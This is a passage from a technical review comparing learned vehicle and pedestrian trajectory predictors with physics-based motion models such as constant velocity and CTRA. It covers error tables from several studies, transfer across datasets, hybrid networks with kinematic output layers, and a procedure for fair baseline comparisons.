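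The Munich paper reports different two-second errors in its text and its table. The text gives 0.97 metres for the plain LSTM and 1.18 for the filter, while the table gives 0.55 and 1.00, so the LSTM is more accurate in both. The networks trained with the lane penalty have lower errors than the plain LSTM in the text but higher errors in the table, where one of them has the same error as CV, about 0.93 metres. At five seconds, the filter's error was 3.91 metres and the plain LSTM's was 2.84.

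The Munich figures are averages over all time steps up to the horizon, whereas the Chalmers table gives the error at each horizon separately. Averaging includes the early steps, where physics models are strongest, so it delays the crossover at which the physics model stops being more accurate. The Chalmers crossover of 0.6 seconds and the Munich crossover of one to two seconds are therefore closer than they look.

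The crossover could also shift with how often new positions arrive. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (2026) compares CV and CA with a recurrent network at different observation rates. Its hypothesis is that at one or two positions per second, the network's advantage over the better of the two physics models falls below 5 percent on straights but not in turns.

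Studies that report no errors for horizons shorter than two seconds can give only an upper limit for the crossover, the horizon at which a learned model becomes more accurate than the physics model. In *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections* (2026), one learned model had a final error of 0.76 metres at two seconds, compared with 0.96 metres for the best of several constant-velocity (CV) variants. At ten seconds, the errors were 2.45 and 3.61 metres.

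A network can also lose its lead again at long horizons. *PhaseShift* (2026) compares learned predictors at signal-controlled intersections with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how drivers follow the car ahead, and with a simple extrapolation that the paper calls constant velocity in one place and constant acceleration in another. All the learned predictors were clearly more accurate at two and five seconds. At ten seconds, at one of the busiest intersections, a network trained on local data had a final error of 5.11 metres, compared with 4.06 for the car-following formula and 4.31 for the extrapolation, even though the network was scored on the best of several samples. The paper suggests that the network's errors built up because it reused its own predictions as input. A network trained on data from several intersections had a final error of 2.04 metres at the same intersection.

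The car-following formula beat simple extrapolation there because ten seconds is long enough for a car to react to the one in front. Over short horizons, simple extrapolation can be more accurate. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) tested CA, with each vehicle kept in its lane, against another car-following model in highway traffic. CA had the smaller mean error at every step of the short horizon, so the truck controller uses it to predict the surrounding vehicles.

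## In which situations a physics model is more accurate

Mean errors by horizon combine parked cars, cars on straight roads and turning cars. A physics model can be more accurate for some of these groups even when it is less accurate on average. Two studies separated results by situation, one using Waymo recordings in 2022 and the other using Argoverse 2 in November 2026. Both used CV as the main physics model, and neither tested CTRA.

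### Vehicles that the Waymo challenge leaves out

Waymo's prediction challenge scores only selected road users, who account for about 7 percent of the trajectories in the dataset. In *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, Muñoz Sánchez et al. tested three predictors on these road users and on all the others.

CV assumed that the road user would keep its last recorded velocity. An LSTM used only the road user's own motion over the past second. MotionCNN, a convolutional network that had come third in the challenge, also used the map and the surrounding traffic. It output six paths, and only the best one counts toward its scores. The researchers trained the LSTM on all trajectories, but they downloaded a MotionCNN that had been pretrained only on the selected ones.

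The table gives the mean error in metres at each horizon for the selected vehicles.

| Horizon | CV | LSTM | MotionCNN, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| 1.1 s | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 3.1 s | 5.66 | 2.76 | 2.14 |
| 5.1 s | 14.1 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| 7.6 s | 27.3 | 15.8 | 10.1 |

CV's error was 4 millimetres smaller than MotionCNN's at 0.1 seconds but twice as large at 1.1 seconds. If each model's error grows as a power of time between these two horizons, CV is more accurate than MotionCNN for about the first 0.14 seconds and more accurate than the LSTM for about the first 0.25 seconds. Both times are shorter than the 0.6 seconds for CTRA in the Chalmers thesis, but Waymo had chosen these vehicles partly because CV predicts them badly.

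The next table includes the vehicles the challenge leaves out, and its groups overlap. The errors are average displacement errors in metres, averaged again over 16 horizons from 0.1 to 7.6 seconds.

| Vehicles | CV | LSTM | MotionCNN, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected for the challenge | 3.893 | 2.025 | 1.482 |
| Not selected | 0.640 | 0.391 | 0.806 |
| Straight path | 2.872 | 1.549 | 1.342 |
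| Path not straight | 2.747 | 1.693 | 1.297 |
| Standing throughout | 0 | 0.030 | 0.629 |
| Standing, then starting | 0.821 | 0.828 | 1.058 |
| Moving, then stopping | 1.442 | 0.581 | 0.861 |
| Seen for the whole past second | 1.089 | 0.574 | 0.836 |
| First seen at most 0.3 s before the prediction | 1.387 | 1.364 | 1.868 |
| First seen 0.1 s before the prediction | 1.316 | 1.449 | 2.745 |

On the vehicles outside the selection, CV beat MotionCNN but not the LSTM. Standing vehicles explain most of CV's lead over MotionCNN. They make up 53 percent of all trajectories, and CV leaves them where they are. Even the best of MotionCNN's six paths moved them by 0.63 metres on average. If more than about a quarter of the unselected vehicles were standing, MotionCNN must have been more accurate than CV on the rest. MotionCNN was also more accurate than CV on vehicles that had been visible for the whole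 past second.

Whether a standing vehicle will stay still is unknown at the time of prediction. Another 18 percent of trajectories belong to vehicles that stand still during the past second and move later, so about one standing vehicle in four sets off within eight seconds. Across both groups, the average error is 0.21 metres for CV, 0.23 for the LSTM and 0.74 for MotionCNN. CV has the lowest error because it predicts that no standing vehicle will start moving, which would be dangerous to assume about a car waiting to pull out. This result may not hold for CTRA, which did far worse than CV on stationary cars in the Chalmers test.

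For vehicles first seen 0.1 seconds before the prediction, CV's error was half MotionCNN's and slightly below the LSTM's. The LSTM did better on the study's other score, which gives more weight to long horizons (3.64 metres, against 4.18 for CV). CV probably also started with an unrealistically accurate speed estimate. Waymo appears to compute its tracks offline, according to *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, and an offline tracker can use later frames to estimate a newly visible car's speed.

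Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two networks to their training data. Vehicles that remain stationary throughout make up only about 0.1 percent of the selected trajectories, and those that start from a standstill about 0.08 percent, so MotionCNN was trained on very few examples of either. This convincingly explains why the network predicts movement for parked cars, but the study did not isolate the effect of the training data. The two networks also differ in design and inputs, and the researchers did not retrain MotionCNN on all the trajectories. They expect retraining to improve its predictions for the underrepresented groups, but leave open whether it would worsen those for the selected trajectories.

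### Straight roads and turns

CV's errors on Waymo were about the same for straight paths as for others, although it might be expected to do best on straight roads. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency*, by Gadzhiev and Morochko, compares physics models with learned ones for cars that broadcast their position by radio. These cars send between one and ten messages per second, whereas most networks train on ten positions per second.

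The researchers downsampled five seconds of past motion from Argoverse 2 to four different rates and predicted the next six seconds without a map or neighbouring vehicles. They fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before training. For each rate, they trained ten copies of a small LSTM on 50,000 scenarios and tested them on 24,984 others. The copies started from different random values to show how much the results varied by chance. The table gives the average displacement error in metres for all road users, 92 percent of whom were vehicles.

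| Positions per second | CV | CA | Network trained at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.40 | 10.24 | 3.11 |
| 5 | 4.47 | 8.05 | 3.21 |
| 2 | 4.71 | 6.68 | 3.43 |
| 1 | 5.09 | 5.98 | 3.75 |

The network's error was lower than the better physics model's by 27 to 30 percent on straights and by 24 to 27 percent in turns. Gadzhiev and Morochko had predicted an advantage of less than 5 percent on straights at the two lowest rates. The measured advantage at two positions per second was 27.1 percent (99.4 percent confidence interval, 25.2 to 28.7), so their prediction was clearly wrong.

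Their definition of "straight" probably explains this surprising result. It covers every road user whose heading changes by less than 15 degrees, as happened in three quarters of the scenarios, so a car that brakes for a junction or pulls away from a light counts as straight. CV holds the last speed for six seconds, while the network can learn how drivers typically slow down and speed up. Gadzhiev and Morochko propose this explanation but did not measure speed changes. The Waymo results fit it, because CV's error on stopping vehicles was two and a half times the LSTM's. Neither study reports results for cars cruising at a steady speed, where CV should be strongest.

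CA did worst at ten positions per second, where differencing noise is largest. CV's accuracy also depends on how its velocity is calculated. The version in the table uses the last two positions. When the researchers instead used the mean velocity over all five seconds, CV's error for vehicles in a separate validation set rose from 4.65 to 8.35 metres. They suspect that the original CV baseline for Argoverse 2, which had an error of 7.75 metres, used the mean velocity. Against this weaker version, the network's advantage on vehicles would have been roughly 60 percent instead of 30.

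These errors are all averages over six seconds or final errors at six seconds, so they do not show which model is better in the first second. The errors are also large. At ten positions per second, the network's final error was 8.25 metres, compared with 11.62 metres for CV, and 81 percent of its predictions ended more than 2 metres from the true position. Gadzhiev and Morochko consider the network in its current form unfit for use in a planner. A car also couldn't use their path groups to choose between the models, because whether a path counts as straight depends on what the driver does next.

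### Why a network loses to constant velocity

The two studies point to four possible reasons why a physics model is sometimes more accurate than a learned one: the behaviour is rare in the training data, the history is too short, the inputs are unlike those seen in training, or the learned model fails to use velocity. The studies cleanly tested only the effect of unfamiliar inputs.

The evidence on rare behaviour is mixed. Road users who moved less than a metre made up 1.8 percent of the Argoverse 2 test set, and they were probably about as rare in training. The network still did about as well as CV on them at ten, five and two positions per second, and 24 percent better at one position per second. But CV had to calculate speed from slightly noisy positions, so it was a weaker baseline than on Waymo, where it predicted that parked cars would stay exactly in place.

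*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, Yao's 2026 dissertation, reports a more controlled experiment. Yao trained QCNet, an attention-based network, on Argoverse 2, once on only the selected road users and once on everyone in the scene. Testing on Waymo instead of Argoverse 2 raised the final error of the most probable path by 71.5 percent with selected-only training and 46.4 percent with training on everyone. Training on everyone did not help when QCNet was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2. The best-of-six average error then rose by 94.8 percent, compared with 83.5 percent with selected-only training. Both tests scored only the selected road users and included no physics model, so they can't show whether broader training would remove CV's advantage on parked cars.

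A short history alone did not make CV more accurate than the network in the Argoverse 2 test. With only the last five positions, covering 0.4 seconds, the network's error rose from 3.11 to 3.62 metres, and its advantage over CV shrank from 29 to 18 percent. The late-detected vehicles in the Waymo study had even less history. Gadzhiev and Morochko also trained this network specifically on five positions, whereas a network that normally receives a full track is given unfamiliar input when it gets only two frames.

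The network trained at ten positions per second was then tested on unfamiliar input, using tracks of the same vehicles made sparser in three ways. Errors are again in metres.

| Positions per second | CV | Sparse positions fed in directly | Last position repeated | Gaps filled by linear interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.47 | 17.26 | 7.44 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 4.71 | 34.02 | 14.89 | 3.47 |
| 1 | 5.09 | 38.19 | 15.12 | 4.18 |

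The network receives each position and the step from the previous one, but not the time between them. A car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second and 15 metres in a full second. If the network treats the 15-metre step as a tenth of a second's movement, the car appears to be travelling at 150 m/s. Filling the gap by repeating the last position produces nine steps of zero and then a jump of 15 metres. Linear interpolation restores steps of the usual size, and the network is then more accurate than the constant-velocity (CV) model again. The network, scenes and true paths were the same in all three versions, so the form of the input must have caused the difference. CV avoids the problem by dividing each step by the actual time interval.

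Gadzhiev and Morochko found the fourth cause by accident in a short trial run before the main experiment. The network received positions but not the steps between them, and its validation error was 12.3 metres, compared with 4.3 for CV. They concluded that it had not learned to use velocity, even though velocity follows from subtracting one position from the next. They added the steps as inputs, but they also changed the input scaling and prevented training from ending within the first ten rounds, so the later improvement can't be credited to the steps alone.

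### Predictors moved to other cities and datasets

Data from another country or other sensors can also differ from a network's training data (a distribution shift). A physics model has no training data, so there is no such mismatch, but its error can still rise if the new traffic is harder to predict or the measurements are worse.

In *CAMNet*, Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia (2025) present one of the few recent transfer studies of vehicles to report a physics baseline. They trained several networks on Argoverse 2 and tested them on radio messages that 11 roadside receivers in Modena, Italy, had collected from vehicles over about a month. They then trained the networks further on part of the Modena data. Their own network, also called CAMNet, accounts for interactions between vehicles. The table gives average displacement errors in metres over six seconds, with one predicted path per vehicle.

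| Test | CV | LSTM | CAMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, US cities | 2.33 | 2.01 | 3.01 |
| Modena, no further training | 7.56 | 7.98 | 17.38 |
| Modena, after further training | 7.56 | 4.20 | 13.65 |

The LSTM was 14 percent better than CV in the United States. In Modena it was 6 percent worse than CV at first, but 44 percent better after further training on local data. CAMNet was worse than CV in all three tests when it predicted a single path. Grasselli and colleagues write that CAMNet surpassed CV after further training, but this holds only for the best of its six paths, which had an error of 7.36 metres.

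The CV column also shows how much harder the Modena data were. The LSTM's error quadrupled after the move, but CV's more than tripled, so most of the LSTM's increase may have nothing to do with what it had learned. Grasselli and colleagues point to more complex routes in Modena, and fewer of the vehicles there were almost stationary.

It is also unclear whether Italian driving or the data format hurt the LSTM. The cars send a new message when, for example, they have moved 4 metres, or about every 0.4 seconds at 10 m/s, and the researchers filled the gaps by interpolation. The LSTM was therefore tested on new roads and artificially smooth tracks at the same time. In the United States comparison, CV's final error was above 2 metres for 94 percent of the Argoverse 2 vehicles, although many were stationary or moving slowly. A speed error of 0.33 m/s leads to an error of about 2 metres after six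 seconds, so this CV model probably suffered from differencing noise, which may explain part of the LSTM's 14 percent lead.

Other transfer studies report large losses in accuracy but include no physics baseline. *COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested QCNet, trained on Argoverse 2, on roads in two South Korean cities. The average error of the best of its several predicted paths was 0.77 metres, and fell to 0.18 metres after retraining only the part of the network that produces the paths. The Korean recordings also provide two seconds of past motion instead of five, so the country was again not the only difference.

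Yao's dissertation avoids that problem by giving both datasets the same length of history and a horizon of 4.1 seconds. When models trained on Argoverse 2 were tested on Waymo, the average error of the most probable path rose by 46 percent for QCNet and 76 percent for Forecast-MAE, another attention-based network. A much smaller network, which represents tracks, lanes and predictions as polynomial curves, had practically the same error on both datasets. In the other direction, however, its error rose by 78 percent and QCNet's roughly doubled, although the Waymo training set was more than twice as large. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) had already found in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* that all their models transferred poorly from Waymo to Argoverse 2. Yao suggests that noisier tracks and harder manoeuvres in the Argoverse 2 test could be responsible. Testing CV or CTRA on both datasets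 would have helped to check this by showing how much harder one test set was for a predictor with no training.

The largest transfer study has the same gap. In *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23. Error tended to increase with their measure of the difference between the two datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean that both rank the dataset pairs in exactly the same order. The ratio of average speeds alone gave a correlation of 0.62. Errors in metres are larger in fast traffic, so part of the relationship may reflect how difficult the test data are rather than what the network failed to learn.

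Neural networks don't always transfer poorly. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the results of two established networks, Wayformer and MTR, on datasets they had not been trained on as promising, and as a sign that networks can learn transferable patterns from enough data. In Modena, CV beat the better network by only 6 percent. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general rule that physics models are more accurate in new places.

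### Pedestrians

For pedestrians, CV is a strong baseline even over several seconds, while turning models do badly. In *TrajEvo*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025) compared physics models on the ETH-UCY pedestrian recordings over 4.8 seconds. The average error was 0.52 metres for CV, 0.84 for CTRV, 1.44 for CA and 1.30 for a model that is essentially CTRA. People can stop or turn almost on the spot, and the same sideways noise gives a turn-rate error ten times larger at 1.5 m/s than at 15 m/s. Whether networks do better than CV depends on the study. The LSTM in the Waymo study was more accurate than CV for pedestrians overall, but Gadzhiev and Morochko's network had an error 8 percent above CV's at ten positions per second and 24 percent above it at one. They suspect that vehicles dominated its training. Recent networks clearly beat CV on ETH-UCY, but when Zhao and colleagues tested three of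 them on drone recordings from Stanford that were not in the training data, a version of CV with 20 randomly varied paths had a best-of-20 average error of 16.3 pixels, compared with 14.6, 17.1 and 46.8 for the networks. In *Motion Prediction: AI Isn't Always Superior*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich also describe CV as competitive for short-term pedestrian prediction, but warn that ETH-UCY contains only people on pavements, so the results may not apply to someone stepping into the road.

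## Learned predictors with a motion model inside

Many predictors combine motion equations with another method. Some use a physics path for the near future and blend it into a path based on the recognised manoeuvre. In others, a network predicts how the driver will accelerate and steer, and motion equations turn these controls into positions. A predictor can also compute several physics paths and use a network to weight them.

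### Blending over time

Houenou, Bonnifait and colleagues (2013), in *Vehicle Trajectory Prediction based on Motion Model and Maneuver Recognition*, combined a constant yaw rate and acceleration model (CTRA under its other name) with a manoeuvre recogniser. The recogniser compares the vehicle's path with the centre lines of the lanes and selects a manoeuvre from a fixed list. The final prediction is a weighted average,

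position = w(t) · CTRA position + [1 − w(t)] · manoeuvre position,

where w falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end of the prediction. On recordings of human driving, Houenou and colleagues reported a high recognition rate and better accuracy for the combined path.

Suppose, in the lane change where CTRA overshot its target lane, that the prediction starts when the turn rate peaks and the horizon T is four seconds. The weight is w = 1 − 3(t/T)² + 2(t/T)³, one of many curves that fall smoothly from 1 to 0. The recogniser identifies the lane change, but its predicted path runs half a second behind the real car.

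| Sideways error | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRA | 0.1 m | 0.8 m | 3.3 m |
| Manoeuvre path | 0.7 m | 0.7 m | 0.3 m |
| Blend | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |

The blend does so well partly by luck, because CTRA overshoots while the manoeuvre path lags, and their errors offset each other. If the recogniser wrongly predicts that the driver will stay in the old lane, the blend is off by 0.2 metres after one second and 2.8 metres after three. The physics part limits the effect of recognition errors in the first second, but much less after that.

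### Predicting the controls

*Deep Kinematic Models for Kinematically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Predictions* (Cui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) puts the motion equations inside the network. Most networks at the time output positions directly, and a program then calculated the heading from successive positions. The calculated heading can be very inaccurate for slow vehicles. If a car creeps forward 1 centimetre between two predicted points and the second point is 1 centimetre off to the side, the heading is off by 45 degrees.

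The deep kinematic model instead predicts an acceleration and a steering angle for each time step. It limits them to 8 m/s² and 45 degrees and passes them to a kinematic bicycle model, which calculates the next position, heading and speed. The following step starts from that result. With the turn rate in place of the steering angle, one step of length Δt is

v_new = v + aΔt  and  θ_new = θ + ωΔt

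x_new = x + v cos θ Δt  and  y_new = y + v sin θ Δt.

The network can be trained without recordings of the pedals or steering wheel because the motion model's equations are differentiable. The training program calculates how a small change in one acceleration would change all later positions, then adjusts the network to reduce the position error.

Cui and colleagues, then at Uber's self-driving unit, tested the method on 240 hours of driving in several US cities, excluding vehicles that did not move. Their network took an overhead image of the scene and output three paths, and they scored only the most probable one. They called a path infeasible if it contained a turn tighter than the vehicle could make, which for a mid-size car is a turn with a radius below about 3 metres.

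| Method | Position error, 3 s | Position error, 6 s | Heading error, 6 s | Infeasible paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked state rolled forward, no training | 3.99 m | 10.58 m | 18.9° | 0% |
| Network chooses one constant velocity | 1.71 m | 5.79 m | 8.0° | 0% |
| Network with CTRA as its output layer | 1.56 m | 4.61 m | 8.7° | 0% |
| Network outputs positions | 1.34 m | 4.25 m | 7.7° | 26% |
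| Deep kinematic model | 1.34 m | 4.21 m | 4.9° | 0% |

The kinematic layer did not reduce position error at three seconds and barely reduced it at six. It did improve the predicted headings and prevent impossible turns.

*Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that estimating the vehicle's dimensions for the bicycle model can add noise. It cites Trajectron++, a 2020 network that avoids this problem by using a unicycle model controlled by acceleration and turn rate.

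### What the network adds to the physics

Holding the controls at their present values reduces such a predictor to a plain physics model. Constant acceleration and turn rate give CTRA, while constant acceleration and steering angle give the constant-curvature model. The difference in error between this physics model and the full predictor measures the network's contribution.

The frozen path differs slightly from exact CTRA because it is computed in steps of finite length. For a car braking at 2 m/s² with steps of 0.1 seconds, the difference is 0.1 metres after one second. *X-TRACK* removes this error on a straight road by adding a ½Δt² term to each position equation.

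The untrained method in Cui and colleagues' table is close to this frozen version, since it rolls the tracked state forward with the same equations. The network reduced its three-second error by 2.65 metres, and the network with CTRA as its output layer reduced it by 2.43 metres, or 92 percent as much. If this layer keeps one acceleration and one turn rate for the whole path, as its name implies, most of the benefit came from choosing better constants and little from changing them along the way. Even a single constant velocity chosen by the network was far more accurate than rolling the tracked state forward. The tracked values describe the present, whereas the network selects values that suit the next six seconds and can use the map to do so.

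Some of the gain may also come from correcting a noisy starting state. An acceleration error of 0.9 m/s² causes a position error of 4 metres after three seconds. The comparison does not include a plain CV prediction from the tracked speed, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

### CTRA as the output layer

In *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction*, Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch (2025) used a network to predict a new acceleration and turn rate at every step, and CTRA to calculate the path from them. They trained and tested the model on the first Argoverse dataset, using two seconds of past motion to predict the next three. One version predicts all three seconds at once, and the other predicts one second at a time, feeding each result back in as input.

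| Predictor | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| CV, no training | 3.53 m | 7.78 m |
| Network outputs positions | 2.2 m | 5.75 m |
| Network with CV layer, all at once | 1.73 m | 4.00 m |
| Network with CTRA layer, all at once | 1.67 m | 3.71 m |
| Network with CV layer, second by second | 1.66 m | 3.68 m |
| Network with CTRA layer, second by second | 1.60 m | 3.65 m |

Using CTRA instead of CV as the output layer reduced the average error by only 6 centimetres. With the CV layer, the network predicts a new velocity at every step, so it can already describe braking and turning. The large improvement came from adding either layer to a network that output positions. Cui and colleagues found no such improvement when they made their network predict velocities instead of positions. The position-only network in the 2025 study was slightly worse than a plain LSTM from the paper that introduced the dataset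 (2.15 metres), so it may have been a weak comparison. The study also has no result for CTRA alone, so it doesn't show how much the network adds to it.

A predicted path can be accurate even when the controls that produce it are unrealistic. For example, an acceleration that alternates between +10 and −10 m/s² every tenth of a second can move a car back and forth by as little as 2.5 centimetres, which hardly affects a score based on positions. Fertig and colleagues therefore added a training penalty for controls outside set limits. The largest accelerations predicted in each scenario ranged from −34 to 138 m/s² without the penalty and from −1.23 to 5.37 m/s² with it.

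This penalty encourages realistic controls but doesn't guarantee them, unlike the hard limits in the deep kinematic model. The published formula also adds 1 for every time step outside the limits, however large the excess. A slight change in a value doesn't change this count, so ordinary gradient-based training can't use the count alone to determine which way to correct the value.

### When the recordings break the limits

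*X-TRACK* also predicts acceleration and turn rate. The table gives root mean squared errors for it and for a version that outputs positions. The highD dataset consists of drone recordings from German motorways.

| Recording and output | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| highD, positions | 0.48 m | 1.58 m | 3.17 m |
| highD, controls | 0.10 m | 0.71 m | 2.16 m |
| NGSIM, positions | 0.73 m | 2.84 m | 6.44 m |
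| NGSIM, controls | 0.68 m | 3.25 m | 6.67 m |

On highD, predicting controls halved the average error over five seconds, from 1.14 to 0.56 metres. On NGSIM, the average error rose from 1.99 to 2.11 metres, although the one-second error fell slightly. The paper attributes this to NGSIM's inaccurate tracks, which contain accelerations that no car could produce. A network that outputs positions can reproduce these errors, but one that predicts controls within set limits can't. The NGSIM experiment also used only 1,634 training scenarios, compared with 9,604 for highD.

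The two versions differed in more than the kinematic layer. The version that predicts controls received past accelerations and turn rates instead of positions, and it was also trained directly on the error in its predicted controls. The paper includes no plain physics baseline. An acceleration error of 0.2 m/s² produces a position error of 0.10 metres after one second, so CTRA might come close to the network at that horizon on smooth motorway tracks.

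Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), in *TPK*, measured how common impossible motion is in Argoverse 2. They limited a vehicle's acceleration to 8 m/s² and its curvature to 0.3 per metre, which is a minimum turning radius of 3.3 metres. By these limits and similar ones for pedestrians, 27 percent of the recorded paths contained at least one impossible step, and one vehicle appeared to accelerate at 202 m/s². Small tracking errors can produce an impossible step. A car at 1 m/s moves 10 centimetres between frames, so a heading error of just over 1.7 degrees from one frame to the next pushes its measured curvature over the limit.

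HPTR, a transformer-based predictor, exceeded physical limits in 88 percent of its predicted paths. Baden and colleagues added a unicycle model to its output for vehicles and cyclists, and a model with limited acceleration in x and y for pedestrians. They also changed how the network handles interactions between road users. The share of impossible paths fell to zero because the added motion models cannot produce them.

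They describe the loss of accuracy as slight. Their final network had a best-of-six average error of 0.90 metres, compared with 0.82 for HPTR retrained with the same type of position loss, and the error of the most probable path rose from 2.64 to 2.69 metres. But the final network trained for twice as long. With equal training, adding only the kinematic layers raised the best-of-six average error by 28 percent, from 0.82 to 1.05 metres. The official HPTR, with longer training and a different loss, reached 0.69 metres.

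Part of this loss of accuracy comes from the recordings. When Baden and colleagues tried to reproduce the recorded paths without breaking the limits, their average error was 0.21 metres. They treat this as the lowest error a physically feasible predictor could achieve. But their procedure chose the best control one step at a time, so a method that optimised several steps together might follow the recordings more closely.

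The extra error is acceptable if it arises because the predictions don't reproduce tracking noise, but we can't tell from these scores whether that is the cause or the predictions are really less accurate. Feasibility is also a low standard, since every CV path meets it.

### Uncertainty in the controls

A Kalman filter can turn uncertainty in acceleration and turn rate into an ellipse around the predicted position, but its process noise is usually fixed in advance. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (Chugh and Dorn, 2026) extends *X-TRACK* so that the network predicts this uncertainty for each situation. At every time step, the network outputs a mean and a variance for both acceleration and turn rate. The program draws random values from these distributions and runs each set through the motion equations to produce a complete path. The spread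 of the paths gives the ellipse.

Chugh and Dorn also trained several copies of the network from different random starting values. The ellipse grows where the copies disagree. Averaging the copies' predictions reduced the average error on highD from 0.56 to 0.44 metres and the root mean squared error at one second from 0.10 to 0.04 metres. A method that needs less computation, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, reached an average error of 0.54 metres.

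The program draws a new, independent value at every step, but a driver who brakes usually keeps braking. With an acceleration uncertainty of 0.5 m/s² and ten steps per second, independent draws produce a position uncertainty of about 1 metre after five seconds, whereas an error that persists throughout produces 6.3 metres. The network can compensate by predicting larger variances, and apparently did, because its uncorrected ellipses were mostly too large.

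To correct the size of the ellipses, Chugh and Dorn used 685 separate scenarios to find a scaling factor for each horizon, a method called conformal prediction. Ellipses meant to contain the true position 95 percent of the time then did so in 95.4 percent of test cases. This average covers all test traffic, so the figure could be lower for lane changes and higher for steady driving. The correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was only 0.33, so a large ellipse is weak evidence that a particular prediction is inaccurate.

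### Choosing among physics paths

*Vehicle Trajectory Prediction via Neural Fusion of Multiple EKF-Based Trajectory Candidates* (Kim and Kong, 2026) leaves the learned predictor, Trajectron++, unchanged and combines its output with physics-based paths. An extended Kalman filter estimates the vehicle's current state, and five paths start from it: constant velocity, acceleration, braking, left turn and right turn. A small network gives each of these paths and the Trajectron++ prediction a weight, and the final prediction is the weighted average. Kim and Kong used the nuScenes dataset with a three-second horizon.

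This reduced the average error from 0.9035 to 0.7793 metres and the final error from 1.86 to 1.59 metres. Trajectron++ already contains a unicycle model, so the gain did not come from adding motion equations. A motion model prevents physically impossible paths, but the network can still predict the wrong controls.

For each of the six paths, the next table shows how often it was the closest to the true path, its average weight and its average error.

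| Path | Closest of the six | Average weight | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 23.2% | 27.4% | 0.90 m |
| Constant velocity | 50.2% | 49.4% | 1.18 m |
| Acceleration | 7.5% | 6.0% | 3.31 m |
| Braking | 12.5% | 11.2% | 1.98 m |
| Left turn | 3.3% | 3.0% | 1.69 m |
| Right turn | 3.3% | 3.0% | 1.70 m |

In 76.78 percent of samples, at least one of the five physics paths was more accurate than Trajectron++, but every physics path had a larger average error. The percentage uses the best path for each sample, chosen by comparison with the car's actual trajectory, as in CoverNet's physics oracle. When a car brakes, the braking path counts as a success, but its large errors for cars that don't brake affect only its average.

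CV alone gave the closest path in half the samples, so the number of attempts is only part of the explanation, and the size of the errors also matters. Suppose five of ten cars cruise steadily, and CV is off by 0.1 metres for each of them and Trajectron++ by 0.4. The other five brake or turn, and the errors are 2.25 metres for CV and 1.4 for Trajectron++. CV is then better for half the cars, but its average error is higher, at 1.18 metres compared with 0.90, because its 0.85-metre disadvantage on the cars that brake or turn outweighs its 0.3-metre advantage on the steady ones.

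Choosing the best of all six paths in hindsight would reduce the average error to 0.50 metres. The weighting network achieved about 31 percent of that reduction and was more accurate than Trajectron++ in 67.6 percent of samples. Kim and Kong conclude that improving how the paths are selected would now help more than improving the paths themselves.

The candidates also leave out CTRA, since none of them combines a change of speed with a turn. The acceleration path always assumes at least 1.5 m/s² and the braking path at least 2 m/s². For a car that speeds up at 0.5 m/s² on a straight road, CV is off by 2.3 metres after three seconds and the acceleration path is off by 4.5 metres. A CTRA path with the measured acceleration and turn rate would cover such cases if the filter estimated both well.

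The same method reduced the average error of three other predictors much less, by 2.0 percent for CMT, 1.7 percent for LAformer and 0.5 percent for AgentFormer. The AgentFormer figure uses the best of five paths, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The 13.7 percent gain with Trajectron++ may therefore reflect that network's weakness in steady driving, which CV corrects. The physics paths seem to add little to what the other networks had already learned, at least over three seconds. Kim and Kong give no separate results for the first second, when a physics path should help most.

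## How to compare a learned predictor fairly with a physics baseline

To compare a network with a physics model, a researcher has to decide how to tune the physics model, which vehicles to include and how to score the predictions. Any of these choices can change the result, and some can reverse it. The following procedure guards against this:

1. Fit the physics models to the training data as carefully as the network.
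2. Test CV, CA, CTRV and CTRA, and choose among them on validation data.
3. Give both sides the same measurements and the same vehicles.
4. Score the same number of predicted paths on both sides.
5. Test on ordinary traffic as well as on difficult cases.
6. Report errors at each horizon, including 0.5 and 1 second, and for each manoeuvre.
7. Report the largest errors, and a confidence interval for the difference between the two predictors.

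It is best to fix the hypotheses, thresholds and data splits before seeing any test results. Gadzhiev and Morochko did this for *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* by committing theirs to a code repository. They revised the plan three times before the main training runs and kept every version, so readers can check what changed and when.

### Tuning the physics model

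There is more than one way to measure the velocity in a constant-velocity (CV) baseline, and the choice affects the comparison. On Argoverse 2, using the mean velocity over five seconds instead of the velocity from the last two positions nearly doubled CV's error, and would have roughly doubled the network's apparent advantage. Averaging adds the most error when the speed changes. If a car has just slowed steadily from 15 to 5 m/s, its mean velocity is 10 m/s, so after one second the predicted position is 5 metres further ahead than it would be using the current speed.

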